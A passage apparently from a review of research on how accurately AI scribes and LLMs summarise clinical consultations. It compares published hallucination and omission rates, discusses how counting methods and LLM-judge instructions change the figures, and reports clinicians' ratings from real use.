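The Airbnb results also suggest that GPT-4o's difficulty with omissions may not simply come from the task of reviewing summaries. Human annotators caught 63% of the summaries that failed to cover the customer's issue and 46% of those with an inaccuracy, whereas GPT-4o caught 59% and 73%, respectively. These percentages are based on small numbers of flawed summaries, so the evidence is weak.

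Neither comparison shows that people are reliable. According to Fox and colleagues, published human detection rates range from about 25% to 92%, depending on the task and on whether the reviewer has the source. The physicians in the messaging experiment did not have the source. Fox and colleagues did not ask clinicians to review their 500 pairs, so it is unknown whether a doctor with the transcript would catch more than the 36.9% of omissions that the best automatic method found.

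## Error rates in medical notes made from consultations

The best evidence on summarising products already in use comes from AI scribes, which draft notes for clinicians to correct and sign. Published error rates for these notes range from 1.47% to 96.5%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count as an error, who checks for errors, and whether the rate is calculated per sentence, per fact or per note.

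### Errors per sentence and errors per note

The lowest figures come from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They examined 450 notes, nearly all written by GPT-4 and most based on mock British consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors marked 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes as hallucinations (1.47%) and 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts as omissions (3.45%).

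The hallucination rate is a percentage of sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a percentage of sentences in the transcripts, which had nearly four times as many. The omission rate is therefore only a little over twice the hallucination rate, even though there were nine times as many omissions. More small talk in a transcript would also lower the omission rate without changing the note.

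Errors counted as major if they could affect diagnosis or treatment. An individual hallucination was more likely to be major than an individual omission (44% compared with 16.7%), so Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. But omissions were more common, so the notes had more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84).

A clinician signs a whole note, so the share of notes with an error matters more than the share of sentences. The notes averaged about 29 sentences. If every sentence has the same probability $p$ of containing a hallucination, and the errors are independent, the share of $n$-sentence notes with at least one is

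$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-(1-0.0147)^{29} \approx 0.35 .$$

A rate of 1.47% per sentence therefore becomes about 35% per note. The transcripts averaged about 110 sentences, so by the same calculation 98% of notes would have at least one omission and 47% would have a major one.

Assuming that errors are independent is convenient but unrealistic. A scribe that mistranscribes a drug's name may repeat the mistake throughout the note, and some consultations are harder to summarise than others. When errors cluster like this, the same number of errors affects fewer notes. Asgari and colleagues tried 18 set-ups, with 25 notes each, and one set-up produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Calculating that set-up separately lowers the estimated share of affected notes from 35% to about 31%, and clustering within the other set-ups would lower it further.

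The published rates are averages over these experiments, so they do not describe any one product. One of the best set-ups produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions in its 25 notes. But the researchers had refined their prompts by comparing results on the same consultations, so the results might be worse on new ones. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and their first experiments used prompts from the company's product.

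### A census of three commercial scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested finished products in *One note in three*. The previous section describes the same team's experiments on LLM judges. They work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, but they did not use a Composo product in this study.

The team ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C, and collected 565 notes. They used 57 British mock consultations, 45 simulated American ones and 40 that they wrote themselves. Scribe A received transcripts and produced two notes for nearly every consultation, while B and C processed replayed audio and produced one, so the study is not a fair ranking of the products.

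Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 as important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each read the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any proposed error if they could justify rejecting it. GPT-5.4 decided the 812 cases on which they disagreed. In the end, 618 errors were accepted, about one in ten of those reviewed.

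These findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Several searches often found the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate about 265 distinct errors. If those errors had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 37% of the notes, so here too they were somewhat clustered.

| Kind of failure | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations | Example |
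|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergy or medication details | 111 | 47 | 33 | The note gives half the paracetamol dose that the doctor specified. |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | The patient's name is inaudible, and the note supplies "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 32 | 22 | The doctor suspects gastroenteritis, but the note contains only the advice that follows from it. |
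| Invented date | 44 | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes a specific calendar date. |
| Examination that never took place | 42 | 13 | 10 | The note of a telephone consultation describes a rash as if the doctor had seen it. |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 2 | 1 | The note records a splint that the doctor had decided against. |

In the last example, the doctor proposed a thumb spica, a kind of splint, then said, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two scribes wrote that the spica had been applied. This happened in only one consultation, so it doesn't show how common the error is. The missing diagnoses all came from Scribe A.

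Some errors could be dangerous. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies is inaudible, but one note records an aspirin allergy. A doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. On the severity rubric described earlier, 476 of the 617 graded findings were critical, although the review process had removed most of the minor errors before grading.

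None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would normally supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates, 140 notes (24.8%) still contain at least one failure. The rate for scribes with a patient record could be higher or lower than this, because the record might not prevent every invented identity or date, but it might prevent other errors, such as a wrong entry in the medication list.

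Clinicians checked a small sample of the findings. A physician who co-wrote the study upheld 20 of 21, and a clinician not otherwise involved upheld 12 of 12. But the samples also included 13 proposed errors that the models had rated important and then rejected, and the clinicians accepted all 13 as errors, so they turned down only one of the 46 items. The strict rules may have excluded many real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree when someone points out a possible error. There is no way to tell which from the study.

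The census also does not compare the scribes' notes with notes that clinicians wrote for the same consultations. Clinicians' reference notes have many faults too, so the 31.3% figure does not show that scribes do worse than doctors.

### How the reviewer's instructions changed the count

Fox and colleagues measured how much the result depended on their method by having Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 proposed errors in 115 of the notes again, under a more lenient instruction. They told the model to accept an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, even if it was minor or arguable.

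| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors accepted (%) | Notes with an accepted error (%) | Omissions among accepted errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3 | 27.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8 | 54.8 | 33.9 |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding, strict | 10.3 | 27.8 | 23.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0 | 96.5 | 28.2 |

The same notes can therefore have an error rate of 28% under the strict instruction or 97% under the lenient one. Neither is the true rate, because the lenient figure includes faults that few readers would care about and the strict figure leaves out some that the two clinicians considered genuine. All four rows also exclude any error that the original searches missed.

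The choice of model also affected the error rate. With the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4 sided with Claude Opus 5 in 531 of the 812 disagreements in the full census, so the headline figure of one note in three mostly reflects Claude Opus 5's standard rather than a compromise between the models. If GPT-5.5 had reviewed the notes alone, the figure might have been one in two.

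### Omissions as a share of all errors

Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings in the census, a far smaller share than in earlier audits. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, had medical residents read 11 scripted consultations aloud while two commercial scribes ran, then look for errors in the 44 draft notes. They found 127 errors, and 70% of the notes had at least one. Omissions were 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

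*Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five digital scribes on 14 simulated consultations and found that 76.3% of the errors were omissions. The share was highest, at 86.3%, in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024), which tested a general chatbot instead of a scribe.

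| Study | How the researchers found errors | Overall rate | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Residents reviewed notes of scripts they had just read aloud | 2.9 errors per note | 83% and 54% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Graders used a list of required items for each case | Errors in 26.3% of items | 76.3% |
| Kernberg and colleagues | Two experts used a list of items the note should report | 23.6 errors per case | 86.3% |
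| Fox and colleagues | Language models compared notes with transcripts | 1.1 findings per note | 23.1% |

When an audit uses a list of required items, every missing item counts as an error, which helps to explain the high shares in two of the audits. The strict review in the census had the opposite effect: reviewers accepted 24.6% of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of the omissions proposed by the dedicated omission search. It is easy to check a dose but harder to judge whether a note needed to mention a fact, and the reviewers had instructions to reject doubtful cases. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, a quarter were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

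These shares describe the mix of errors, not how much each scribe leaves out. The amount left out may depend partly on the length of the notes. Among the five scribes that Anderson and colleagues tested, the one with the shortest notes averaged 271 words and omitted 34.1% of the required items. The other four averaged 446 to 516 words and omitted 13.3% to 18.7%. Brevity cannot be the whole explanation, because the scribe with the shortest notes also made the most false statements.

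### What clinicians reported in use

All these audits used simulated or scripted consultations, but Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from real clinics for *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians in California used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, usually a few hours after the visit. They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and material from the visit that was inaccurate or credited to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 5.3% of the drafts, at least one error would have posed a serious risk if left uncorrected.

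The omission rate is close to the 15.4% of notes with a verified omission in the census, but the two rates are based on different standards. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician whether the draft lacked anything they would have included, and the physicians answered mostly from memory. A physician who had forgotten a detail could not report it as missing. The physicians had also volunteered to try the scribe, and most rated fewer notes than the researchers had requested.

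According to data from the scribe's vendor, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unchanged, though some of these may have needed no changes. The published figures do not show how many of the serious errors reached the final record.

In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed voluntary written comments from physicians at a large US hospital system about an AI scribe made by Abridge. Over 16 months, 470 physicians used the scribe for 50,123 consultations but left only 467 comments. The researchers removed comments unrelated to safety and sorted the remaining 390 by topic. The largest group, 18.5%, concerned medication, including misspelled drug names, wrong doses and unclear instructions. Another 9.5% concerned mistakes about who had said something or who was present.

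The 18.5% is a share of comments, not notes, and a few people wrote most of the comments. Only 55 physicians commented, and one wrote 151 of the 467 comments. The second-largest group of comments concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented so often. The low number of comments doesn't show that errors were rare, since physicians can correct a note without reporting the problem. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the comments as signs that safety problems exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

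The form of the question can also affect how satisfied clinicians seem. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), clinicians rated 494 notes and gave favourable ratings for accuracy in 86.6% of cases and for thoroughness in 82.5%. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* (2025), 28 of 33 comments about accuracy were negative, as were 16 of 21 about completeness. The same scribe could produce both results, because people asked to rate every note also rate the good ones, while people making comments tend to mention what went wrong.

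Medical notes can be rated highly even when they have omissions. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) reports deleted words or omissions from all six scribes tested, yet evaluators rated the notes from each scribe as good or excellent.

### Content that nobody said aloud

When an AI scribe's note is checked against a clinician's note, some apparent omissions are facts that were never spoken aloud. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, separated these from content that a model had dropped. They used recordings of 45 rehabilitation sessions and split the therapists' notes into 862 claims. Five language models then voted on whether the transcript supported each claim. The majority found support for 387 claims and none for the other 475. Therapists often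 record things they see or measure, such as how steadily a patient walks, without mentioning them during the session.

The researchers tested general language models with prompts they had written, not commercial scribes. Notes by one model, Qwen3-235B, included 64.1% of the therapists' claims that the transcript supported and 17.3% of those it didn't. The model's notes lacked 532 of the therapists' claims, but the transcripts supported only 139 of these. An evaluation that used the therapists' notes as the reference would therefore have counted nearly four times as many omissions as the model could have avoided.

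The split between supported and unsupported claims is approximate, because all five models agreed on only 381 of the 862 claims. Among those 381, Qwen3-235B's notes conveyed 80.8% of the supported claims and 7.6% of the unsupported ones. The fall from 17.3% to 7.6% for unsupported claims suggests that the majority vote had put some claims in the wrong group.

Hossain and colleagues also tried to recover what the models had dropped. They extracted a list of medical concepts from each transcript, found those missing from the draft, and had a model add them. For Qwen3-235B, this raised coverage of the supported claims from 64.1% to 68.7%. But across three models, the revisions added an average of 22 to 50 claims per note to recover about one that the therapist had written down. The transcript supported 75% of the additions, according to a single LLM judge, so the revisions may also introduce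 new errors.

A camera can sometimes capture information that is missing from an audio recording and that better summarising could not recover. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested a scribe on 100 simulated conversations about patients' medicines. The scribe omitted 10 of 2,160 details with video and 358 with audio alone. Without video, its accuracy on the strength and form of each medicine fell from 97% to 28%, presumably because those details are printed on the packet and people seldom read them aloud.
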